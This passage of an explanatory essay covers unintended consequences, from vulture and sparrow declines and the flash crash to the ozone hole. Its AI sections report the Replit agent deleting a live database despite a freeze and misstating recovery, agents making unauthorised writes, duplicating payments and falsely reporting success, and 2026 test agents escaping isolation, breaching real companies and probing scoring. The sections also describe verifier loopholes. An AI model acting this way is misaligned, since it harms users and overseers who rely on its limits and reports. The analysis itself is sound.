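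Smallpox eradication is a counterexample. Health workers drove the virus to extinction in the wild, with the last natural case in 1977, and nothing that people valued depended on it. Ending vaccination did have a side effect, because the smallpox vaccine also protects against the related disease mpox. Anne Rimoin and colleagues (2010) found that mpox had become about 20 times as common in part of the Democratic Republic of Congo as it had been in the 1980s. Health officials had considered this risk when they ended vaccination, and it was small compared with the harm from smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

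Ecological surprises can also be welcome, as happened with the control of rinderpest, a viral cattle disease eradicated by 2011. The virus reached East Africa in the late nineteenth century and killed wild grazing animals as well as cattle. After vets vaccinated the cattle around the Serengeti, the number of wildebeest grew roughly fivefold between the early 1960s and the late 1970s. The wildebeest ate the grass that had fuelled fires, which allowed trees to spread. Ricardo Holdo and colleagues (2009) estimated that the ecosystem probably changed from releasing carbon to storing it. Removing the virus changed the landscape mostly by reversing the effects of its recent arrival.

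Macquarie looks unusual among island eradications. Holly Jones and colleagues (2016) reviewed 251 eradications of invasive mammals on 181 islands and found that 236 native species had benefited and seven had suffered. People may have been more eager to report benefits than harms, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

In weed biocontrol, scientists release an insect or other organism to attack an invasive plant. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) reviewed 512 agents released around the world and concluded that over 99% had caused no known significant harm to other plants. It found records of 43 agents attacking 140 plants other than their targets, but rated the damage as moderate or worse for only 11 of those plants. The two worst agents were a moth that attacks native cacti in North America and a weevil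 that attacks native thistles there.

A report of "no known harm" is reliable only if someone has looked carefully for harm. If more than 99% of 512 agents were harmless, at most five were not. Five is 1% of all the agents, but nearly 12% of the 43 that biologists had recorded attacking other plants. The rate among properly checked agents could be anywhere between those figures, depending on how many of the other 469 anyone had surveyed. Suckling and Sforza accept that some effects may have escaped notice, but argue that biologists would probably have spotted a collapse in a native plant. This is reasonable for a common plant near a university, but less so for a rare one in a remote area.

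Their review also covers only direct damage to plants. In Montana, scientists released gall flies to control knapweed, and the flies' larvae became winter food for deer mice. Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway (2006) found that mice testing positive for hantavirus, which can kill people, were over three times as abundant where this food was available. The flies had attacked the right plant, so they would count as safe in a survey of plants. Pearson and Callaway did not show that anyone had caught the virus as a result.

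The good record of weed biocontrol also depends on precautions. Before a release, scientists test which plants the agent will eat, and regulators reject many candidates. Early tests had indicated that the thistle weevil could feed on native thistles, but the people who approved it cared little about those plants. Suckling and Sforza think regulators would refuse the two worst agents today. A failure rate of around 1% among screened releases is therefore weak evidence about unscreened schemes, such as the sparrow campaign.

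A low rate may also conceal a large average cost. If one release in 200 does 50 times as much harm as a typical release does good, the programme is still clearly worthwhile. If it does 500 times as much, the harm outweighs all the benefits. The four failures suggest that the size of the worst losses is very uncertain, even long after the event:

| Case | Where the gap lay | Estimated harm | Time to recognition | Main doubt |
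|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's vultures | Model | About 104,000 deaths a year | 10 years for the cause, 30 for the human cost | The effect shrinks when state trends are included |
| China's sparrows | Government's model, despite warnings | 20% of the famine's crop loss and nearly 2 million deaths | About 2 years | National totals rest on extrapolation |
| German spruce | Objective and model | 20–30% of timber production | About a century | Unsuitable sites may explain much of the loss |
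| Macquarie Island | Reliance on a virus to control rabbits | Changes to nearly 40% of the island; over A$24 million | 6 to 8 years | The virus may have mattered more than the cats |

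## What have automated systems and AI agents damaged so far?

An automated selling program helped set off a stock market crash in 2010. Electronic exchanges record every trade to the second, so their failures are easier to trace than the loss of a bird population. Investigators could reconstruct the crash almost moment by moment, but they still disagree about its causes.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

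US share prices were already falling that afternoon, partly because investors worried about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. An E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and one contract is worth $50 times the index. Mother Jones (2010) named the seller as Waddell & Reed of Kansas.

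The company left the sale to an algorithm that was programmed to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to the CFTC and SEC's joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb. Heavy trading usually means that many people are willing to buy, so a seller who supplies a small share of it should barely move the price. On 6 May the algorithm sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using human traders and several algorithms that also factored in price and time.

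Volume, however, includes trades that the sale itself brings about. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. The resales raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. In a simplified version, B contracts would change hands every minute anyway, and each contract the algorithm sells leads to k trades in the same minute, including the first sale. The volume in minute t is then

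V(t) = B + 0.09k × V(t − 1).

If k is below about 11, the volume settles at B/(1 − 0.09k):

| Trades per contract sold, k | Total volume, as a multiple of B | Algorithm's sales per minute, as a share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 8 | 3.6 | 32% |
| 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 12 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The equation shows how such an algorithm can speed up when no new buyer has arrived, although real traders do not resell at a constant rate. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 while selling about 2,000 to reduce their holdings. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) also attributes the speed of the sale to the 9% rule combined with this "hot potato" trading.

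The high-frequency traders did not intend to hold the contracts for long. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every account that traded the E-mini over four days and found that the combined net holdings of all such middlemen never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The algorithm sold about 35,000 in its first 13 minutes, so other buyers had to take most of them, and they wanted a lower price. By 2:45:28, although trading volume was very high, outstanding buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

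The exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price stabilised. Preliminary figures from the SEC (2010) show the S&P 500 down 4.35% on the day at 2:40 and 8.58% at its lowest, a few minutes later. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier level. By then, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had gone through at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled only those trades, so an investor whose automatic order had sold shares at half price had to accept the loss.

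It is less clear whether the sale would have caused a crash in a healthier market. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared five crashes with a theory that predicts how far a sale of a given size should move prices. The fall in 2010 was larger than predicted, which suggests that the speed of the selling made it worse. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, emphasise arbitrage more. Traders normally buy futures when they are cheap and sell the matching shares elsewhere, which gives a seller of futures access to buyers in every market. Menkveld and Yueshen present evidence, which they call suggestive, that this arbitrage broke down and left the fund with only the buyers in the futures market. They add in INSEAD Knowledge that the first stocks whose prices differed between exchanges were also the first to crash.

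The role of the high-frequency traders is also in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 draft that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In the published version, they report that the traders' behaviour did not change as prices fell. If so, the traders contributed by following their usual rules in unusual conditions. In 2015 American authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but it is doubtful that his orders could have caused the crash.

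These accounts mostly differ over why the market could not absorb the sale. Under any of them, a minimum price would have stopped the algorithm. Somebody at the company chose to leave price out of the algorithm's objective. Its model also left out the effect of the company's own selling on trading volume.

### A chatbot update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

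During training, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that score well on several signals. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made other changes involving users' stored memories and newer data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. To see how this can happen, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If clicks have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer scores 8 − 3w overall and the flattering one 6 + 3w. Training favours the flattering answer once w exceeds a third, even though the main signal can still have almost two-thirds of the weight and scores the honest answer higher.

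The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such a trial measures much the same thing as the feedback buttons, so it was unlikely to reveal a model that pleased people too much. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

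OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff had concluded something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday, four days after the release began, they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Neither post estimates how many of them acted on bad advice, so the size of the harm is unknown.

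OpenAI already knew that models could be sycophantic and had published guidelines against it. The failure was therefore mainly one of monitoring, because the company had no measurement of sycophancy that could stop a release.

### What office agents change without permission

An *agent*, a language model that can use software tools, can cause harm directly by sending the wrong email or deleting the wrong record, whereas a chatbot does most of its harm through people who follow its advice. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a benchmark that measures how often agents cause such harm when the user's request is harmless and nobody is trying to mislead the agent.

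SABench has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, it lists the changes that the user has authorised. A *write* is any action that changes stored data or sends something, and *collateral damage* is any write an agent carries out that is not authorised. SABench also allows a little bookkeeping, such as marking a message as read after replying to it.

In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint about a software timeout. The company also has an open internal ticket about the same fault. The agent is authorised to reply to the client, but four of the eleven models replied and also commented on the ticket. A checker that looked only for the reply would have given them full marks.

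Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Agents made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each completed about 88% of the tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of its runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

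Ambiguous requests account for much of the total. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent should ask which one, and no write is authorised until the user answers. Agents made a write before getting an answer in 38.8% of runs on such tasks. The benchmark sets no goal for these tasks beyond asking and counts every run on them as having met the goal, which inflates the 12.8%. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, agents made an unauthorised write in 60 of the 1,477 runs that met the goal, or 4.1%.

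On those same tasks, agents failed in 239 runs (14%) and made unauthorised writes in 85 of those failures (about 36%). For example, an agent that replies to the wrong email fails the task and also changes something without permission. On clear requests, ordinary incompetence explains more of the damage than excessive helpfulness does.

Ambiguity also changes the meaning of another headline result. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports rates of 22.1% when the target belongs to a larger structure, such as a series of meetings, and 21.0% when related records sit in another tool, against 9.4% when the target stands alone. That looks like evidence that connections spread harm. The published counts also make it possible to separate the clear requests from the ambiguous ones:

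| Position of the target | All tasks | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of other records | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Reachable by outsiders | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Linked to records in another tool | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |
| Part of a series, thread or hierarchy | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |

When the request was clear, connected records were no more dangerous than isolated ones. The connections seem to have done harm by making it harder to tell which record the user meant. The 76.1% rate comes from only eight tasks, so it may reflect those tasks more than series and threads in general.

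Every model had instructions to ask a short question if the request was ambiguous. An agent that forwards one of Alice's two emails without asking may have lacked knowledge because it didn't notice the other, or it may have noticed both and guessed anyway, disregarding a limit it had been given. The benchmark records that the email was forwarded but cannot show which of these happened.

SABench also measures authorisation, not harm. About half of the runs with unauthorised writes affected something that people outside the workspace could see, and the rest included trivial changes such as the ticket comment. Three human reviewers judged 106 of the writes without knowing how the benchmark had classified them. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. They were split or unsure on the other 28, so even careful people cannot always tell whether an action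 is authorised. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and most of their developers have since released stronger ones.

### Failed writes and unneeded apps

Real workplaces also contain faulty software and other people's requests. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) present BACKDROP, a benchmark that adds such hazards to tasks from AppWorld, a simulated world of nine apps. They ran 16 models on each task with no hazard, with one hazard at a time, and with every hazard that fitted the task. Combining the hazards reduced the average pass rate from 69.5% to 31.3%.

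That fall is a poor measure of side effects, because two of the four hazards are attempts to redirect the agent. In one, somebody other than the user asks it to change the task, for example by sending a payment elsewhere. In the other, a record contains an unrelated instruction. The other two hazards are closer to an agent damaging something by itself. In the failed-write hazard, an app returns an error that does not show whether the agent's last action took effect. In the boundary hazard, the agent reads text that calls for a change in an app that the task does not require.

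| Model | Pass rate with no hazard | With a failed write | With a boundary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 96.2% | 53.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 91.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 79.1% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.6% | 38.3% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.0% | 28.9% | 45.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 69.5% | 56.6% | 53.6% |

On average, models failed 21.8% of the tasks they could otherwise pass when a write failed, and 19.3% when they faced a boundary request. The boundary result depends on planted text suggesting another app. In this simulation, agents wrote to an app outside the task in 24.5% of runs with such text and 0.5% without it. The user had not explicitly forbidden those apps, so agents that followed the suggestion misjudged their permission without breaking a stated rule.

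After a failed write, agents mishandled the error in about half of runs. In most of those cases, they repeated the action without checking whether it had already worked. The app refused about half of the mistaken repeats, and some others changed nothing, but 41.3% of the mishandled runs produced a duplicate, such as a second payment. Lia and Dipta treat their mishandling rates as upper bounds because they could not always observe the underlying outcome directly.

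Checking whether an action succeeded before retrying it does not always prevent duplicates. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email and similar work, giving them the same error message while varying what had happened. When the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models almost always found the record and stopped, creating duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they created duplicates in 56% of runs.

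Suppose an agent charges a customer and the request times out. The agent checks the list of charges, finds nothing, and charges the customer again. The original charge then appears, ninety seconds after the first attempt. Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out unless the agent knows how long a request can remain in transit. If the first request was lost, the agent has to send it again at some point to complete the task. A delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it appears, so if the delay is longer than the agent waits before resending, the agent will create a duplicate.

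Missing knowledge alone can cause this failure. The agent can have the right objective, understand the danger and investigate carefully, yet still lack a fact it needs because the service does not provide it. Li found that a service can solve much of the problem by accepting a unique key with each request and carrying out only one request per key. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the user would have had no warning.

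### Checkers that overlook extra changes

A benchmark can reveal a side effect only if its checking program tests for it. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) audited the checking programs of two widely used benchmarks. He took correct solutions, made a deliberate change to each, and ran the official checker on the result.

One AppWorld task is to request money from colleagues who have not paid their share of a work dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich's version sent the last one twice and still passed, because the checker confirmed that each person who owed money had received a request for the right amount but did not count the requests. Abrich repeated the final write in 48 tasks built from 16 templates. In 11 templates, the repeat added nothing to the stored data. In the other five, it added a duplicate, which the checker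 rejected in three templates and accepted in all six tasks from the other two.

The gap was wider in WorkArena, whose tasks take place in a browser. When Abrich filled in an extra field that the task didn't mention, the checker, run once after submission, passed all 36 valid attempts. Running it after every entry caught some of the extra fields, but none of the text or reference fields that he filled in last. The checkers were much better at detecting work that hadn't been done correctly. AppWorld's checker rejected all 168 solutions in which he had left something out or entered a wrong value.

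Abrich wrote his changes after reading the checkers' code, so his results prove that the loopholes exist but do not show how often agents trigger them. Because of these loopholes, the pass rates that Lia and Dipta measured with AppWorld's own checker may include some runs with duplicates, although they also built a second grader that looks for side effects.

Developers also use such checkers to train agents. Abrich identified three training methods that use the set of tasks containing the dinner payments, and all three would give the duplicate the same reward as the correct solution. Sending a duplicate does not increase the reward, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, damaging an attribute the proxy omits frees resources that raise the score. Training with this reward therefore would not encourage duplicates, but it also would not correct an agent that already tends to send them.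 For both affected AppWorld templates, adding a single check on the number of new records rejected the duplicates without rejecting any correct solution.

### Agents with access to real systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

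Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledged within days that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development from production. Programmers normally work on a copy of the live system so that their mistakes do not reach it. Lemkin's project lacked that separation, so one bad command was enough to destroy real records.

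The agent disregarded an instruction to change nothing, at least in the sense that it acted against text in its input. It may also not have known that the command would destroy live data. The agent later explained its conduct, but this is weak evidence of why it acted, since a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused the action.

In the 2026 incidents, AI developers wrongly believed that their agents could not reach outside systems. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published by OpenAI, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

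METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had therefore been wrong about how well the test was contained and how well the agents were separated.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the first test to April, at least three months before the disclosure. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

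OpenAI's isolation failed again on 20 September, this time during training, when an agent that was supposed to have restricted internet access contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and had reported the incident by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press also described incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites.

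For the developers, these were mainly failures of knowledge. They wrongly believed that nothing the agents did in the test environment could affect anyone else, so they asked agents to carry out attacks that would have been reckless anywhere else.

The agents' conduct needs a separate explanation. An agent might attack a real company because it has good reason to think the company's servers are part of the exercise, or because it disregards a limit it knows about. Labelling the test's boundaries more clearly would help prevent the first kind of attack but might do nothing to prevent the second. The agent's logs can sometimes show which kind occurred, because an agent that mentions a restriction before breaking it knew about the restriction. If the logs contain no such mention, the agent may or may not have known.

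METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying more to find out how the test would score them than to steal the answers. Nobody had asked them to investigate the scoring. A properly sealed environment would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have had the same reason to pursue that goal.

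## Why are these consequences usually discovered late?

The *detection lag* is the time between the start of a harm and the discovery of its cause. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after the attack began, while scientists took ten years to find out what was killing India's vultures. The lag can be long even when people are already taking the right measurements, as with the ozone layer.

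### CFCs and the ozone layer

In the 1920s, most refrigerators used gases that could poison people or catch fire. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, asked the engineer Thomas Midgley to find a safer gas. Midgley began laboratory work in the autumn of 1928, according to Invention & Technology. He chose dichlorodifluoromethane, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) later sold as Freon.

Midgley's team tested Freon thoroughly for the dangers they had in mind. In *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr*, Kettering recalls that they replaced all the nitrogen in some animals' air with Freon and the animals came to no harm. Midgley once filled his lungs with the vapour of one of these compounds and put out a candle by breathing on it. Kettering praised Freon's high stability, but this stability also allows CFCs such as Freon to survive for decades after they leak into the air.

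In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out where the leaked gas goes. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break them down. They last for about 40 to 150 years, until they drift above roughly 20 kilometres, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

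ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can destroy more ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

People usually notice the damage first, such as dead birds or a murky lake, and then look for a cause. Molina and Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone before anyone had observed a loss. They could do this because the causal chain was short and chemists could measure its reactions in a laboratory. Other researchers had also worked out a similar cycle for nitrogen oxides, partly because they were worried about exhaust from supersonic aircraft. The effect of a cattle drug on public health is much harder to predict because it depends on vultures, dogs and the habits of farmers.

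The theory was right about the chemistry, but later forecasts were badly wrong about the location and size of the damage. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, write that scientists expected to see the effect first at an altitude of about 40 kilometres and expected total ozone to fall by only about 1% a decade. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, point out that people often accepted results from models of 30° north as global estimates. Molina and Rowland's calculations also covered only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, the ozone layer gets cold enough for clouds to form, and reactions on their surfaces convert chlorine into a form that destroys ozone when the sun returns.

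The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since 1956, but many of the readings existed only on paper. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, Jonathan Shanklin joined in 1977 and began working through the backlog. For an open day, he compared the current year's ozone with figures from a decade earlier, expecting a match that would reassure visitors about Concorde and spray cans. But he found that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s, and by 1984 the layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as before. The Survey's team published this in May 1985 and suggested that chlorine was responsible. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had reported low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but few people noticed.

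### What happened to the satellite readings

NASA's software flagged low ozone readings as possibly wrong but kept the data, according to a letter from NASA's Richard McPeters that Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of total ozone, which was reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983. The letter corrects a popular story that NASA could have found the ozone hole first, but its software deleted the low readings as errors. McPeters thought the story began when a colleague who was not directly involved gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

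NASA processed its satellite data about nine months late, so it did not reach the October 1983 readings until the summer of 1984. Staff noticed a jump in the number of flags and checked the satellite against the ground station at the South Pole, the only one whose data they had. The station had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. But its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, so the check cast doubt on readings that were correct. New data from the station confirmed the satellite's low values in October 1984. In December the team submitted a summary to a conference held the following August, three months after the British paper appeared.

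Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings. His letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments, and Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that it reached the team that did. Joe Farman, who led the British work, complained that NASA had flagged about 70% of that October's data and told nobody. His remark comes from an interview quoted in the comments at RealClimate, a climate science blog. The conference summary is good evidence that NASA's staff had noticed before he published, but it took them most of a year, and the blog's own account mainly blames poor communication between separate groups for the delay.

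After the British paper appeared, scientists established the cause in only about two years because they already had a theory. Research flights over Antarctica in 1987 provided the decisive evidence. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, and later amendments phased out CFC production by 2010. UKRI says the discovery led directly to the treaty. But Bhartia and McPeters note that plans for a phase-out were already under way, and credit the discovery with helping the public and policymakers accept a phase-out.

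### Harm that builds up before it shows

CFCs accumulate in the atmosphere, and one year's emissions do little visible damage by themselves. If emissions stay constant, the amount in the air rises until it equals one year's emissions multiplied by the gas's lifetime in years. In 1974 the atmosphere held about five years' worth of production. If the gas has a lifetime of 100 years, constant production would eventually raise that to 100 years' worth, or 20 times as much.

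The stock also falls slowly after emissions stop. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that Antarctic ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2066. The size of the hole also varies with the weather. It was unusually small in 2025, but ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, mainly because of an unusually strong polar vortex. One NASA-affiliated scientist estimated that it would have been about 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level. Someone who compared only those two years would conclude that the treaty was failing.

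Species can disappear with a similar delay. David Tilman, Robert May and colleagues called this an *extinction debt* in a 1994 paper. In their model, a landscape consists of many sites, and p is the share that a species occupies. Each population dies out at rate m and colonises new sites at rate c. If people destroy a share D of the sites, the strongest competitor follows

dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − mp.

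With m = 0.02 and c = 0.025 a year, the species occupies 20% of the landscape before any clearing. If people then clear a random quarter of the sites, its share immediately drops to 15%. Local populations now die out faster than new ones can replace them, so the species will eventually disappear. But it still occupies about 10% of the original landscape a century later, and over 3% after 500 years. A surveyor in year 100 would find a fairly common species and have little reason to connect its slow decline with clearing done a century earlier.

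There is some evidence of extinction debts in real landscapes. Mark Vellend and colleagues (2006) found that forest plants in parts of Belgium and England had still not fully adjusted more than a century after their woods became fragmented. But the size of the debt is often uncertain. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in 2011 that a standard method of predicting extinctions from habitat loss overestimates them. If so, some species that researchers describe as doomed may survive.

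A *buffer* hides harm by making up for a loss until the buffer runs out. If a town pumps 120 units of groundwater a year, rain replaces 100, and the aquifer holds 1,000, the taps run normally for 50 years. The supply then drops by a sixth, although the town has not changed its pumping. Residents get no warning unless someone measures the water level in the well.

Crowding can keep catch rates high while a fish stock shrinks. George Rose and David Kulka (1999) found that trawlers off Newfoundland caught more cod per hour as the stock declined, because the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals that skippers could find. Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

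### What people choose to measure

Organisations mostly monitor what they are trying to achieve, so the dam operator may see its figures improve steadily while the fishery fails. Midgley tested Freon only for fire and poisoning risks, because those were the faults of the older refrigerants, and it passed. OpenAI's release tests did not cover sycophancy, so they could not stop the update that flattered users.

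Measurements that reveal a side effect often began for another purpose. Halley's ozone record started 18 years before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging ozone. Such records are hard to justify in a budget because each year usually looks much like the last. Shanklin acknowledges that they cost money and may not deliver cutting-edge science, but he credits Halley's unbroken series with giving his team an advantage over everyone else.

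### Harm spread too thinly to notice

Even good records may not show a harm that affects many people slightly. For example, a pollutant that raised the yearly death rate from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 would kill 1,400 people a year in a country of 70 million, but no doctor would see enough of the extra deaths to suspect a common cause.

To find the effect, researchers could compare exposed people with unexposed people. They usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% *power*. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations of a normal distribution. If p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, the number of people needed in each group is

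n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00012, so

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.00022 ÷ 0.00002² ≈ 4.3 million.

Groups of that size would have about 430 and 516 deaths in a year. The difference of 86 is only just large enough to detect reliably, because chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about 31.

This calculation assumes researchers already suspect the pollutant. If they screen 100 possible causes and want to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, they need stronger evidence for each one, and the required group grows to about 10 million. It also assumes the groups are otherwise alike. If the exposed people are slightly older, their death rate could be 20% higher for that reason alone, and a larger sample would not correct for the age difference.

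A harm is much easier to detect when it is distinctive. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and by the end of 1961 doctors there and in Australia had linked it to severe limb defects in babies. Those defects were normally so rare that a few cases raised suspicion. If the drug had instead caused a small rise in a common problem, such as miscarriage, it might have stayed on sale for decades.

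### A reference point that moves

People often judge a change against what they remember. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a *shifting baseline syndrome*, in which each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of their careers as normal. If a stock shrinks by 2% a year, it falls by about half over a 35-year career. The next scientist starts from the reduced stock and sees it halve again. After three careers, 12% of the original fish remain, but no scientist has seen the stock fall by more than about half.

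Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, which suggests that younger fishers were unaware of much of the decline. Interviews alone cannot establish how many fish there once were, because memory is unreliable and old fishers may exaggerate their past catches.

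Written records can keep the reference point fixed. NASA's scientists were surprised by the steady decline in the spring ozone average at Halley, in Antarctica, which was visible only in a long series of measurements from one place. The individual values Shanklin reported from Halley in 1983 would not have surprised them, because satellites had occasionally recorded similar values, about 200 Dobson units, over Antarctica since 1970.

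### Warnings that arrive early

Sometimes a warning comes in time and institutions disregard it. The European Environment Agency collected such cases in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type in general use until 1999. The 2001 volume also has a chapter on CFCs, written by Farman. After Molina and Rowland's paper, the United States and a few other countries banned CFCs in most spray cans, but the chemical company DuPont kept making them for other uses. DuPont had promised to stop if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop.

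The agency chose most of these cases because the warnings had proved right, so they show that ignoring a warning can be disastrous but not how often warnings are right. For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, and judged only four to be real false alarms. Many of the others involved actual risks or questions that scientists had not yet settled. The review is useful evidence that critics overstate their case, but it can't be used to estimate how often warnings are false because it omits warnings that came to nothing without anyone complaining.

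A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. If one warning in ten is right and acting on each costs £1 million, acting on all ten is worthwhile when the one real harm would cost more than £10 million. But a ministry or company pays now, while the harm may fall on other people decades later.

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's dilemma fits asbestos well, since builders had put it into millions of homes. It fits CFCs less well, because scientists predicted the danger 11 years before they saw the ozone hole, and industry found substitutes once governments forced it to. Even so, most governments waited for visible damage before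 they agreed to a worldwide limit.

### How speed multiplies the damage

Recognising a harm does not stop it. The *response lag* is the time from recognition until the harm ends. If a harm begins at a rate of 1 unit a year and grows exponentially at rate g, the total damage is

(e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g,

where T is the detection lag plus the response lag.

| Time for the harm to double | Total damage if T is 5 years | Total damage if T is 10 years |
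|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 5 | 10 |
| 10 years | 6 | 14 |
| 2 years | 13 | 89 |
| 1 year | 45 | 1,476 |

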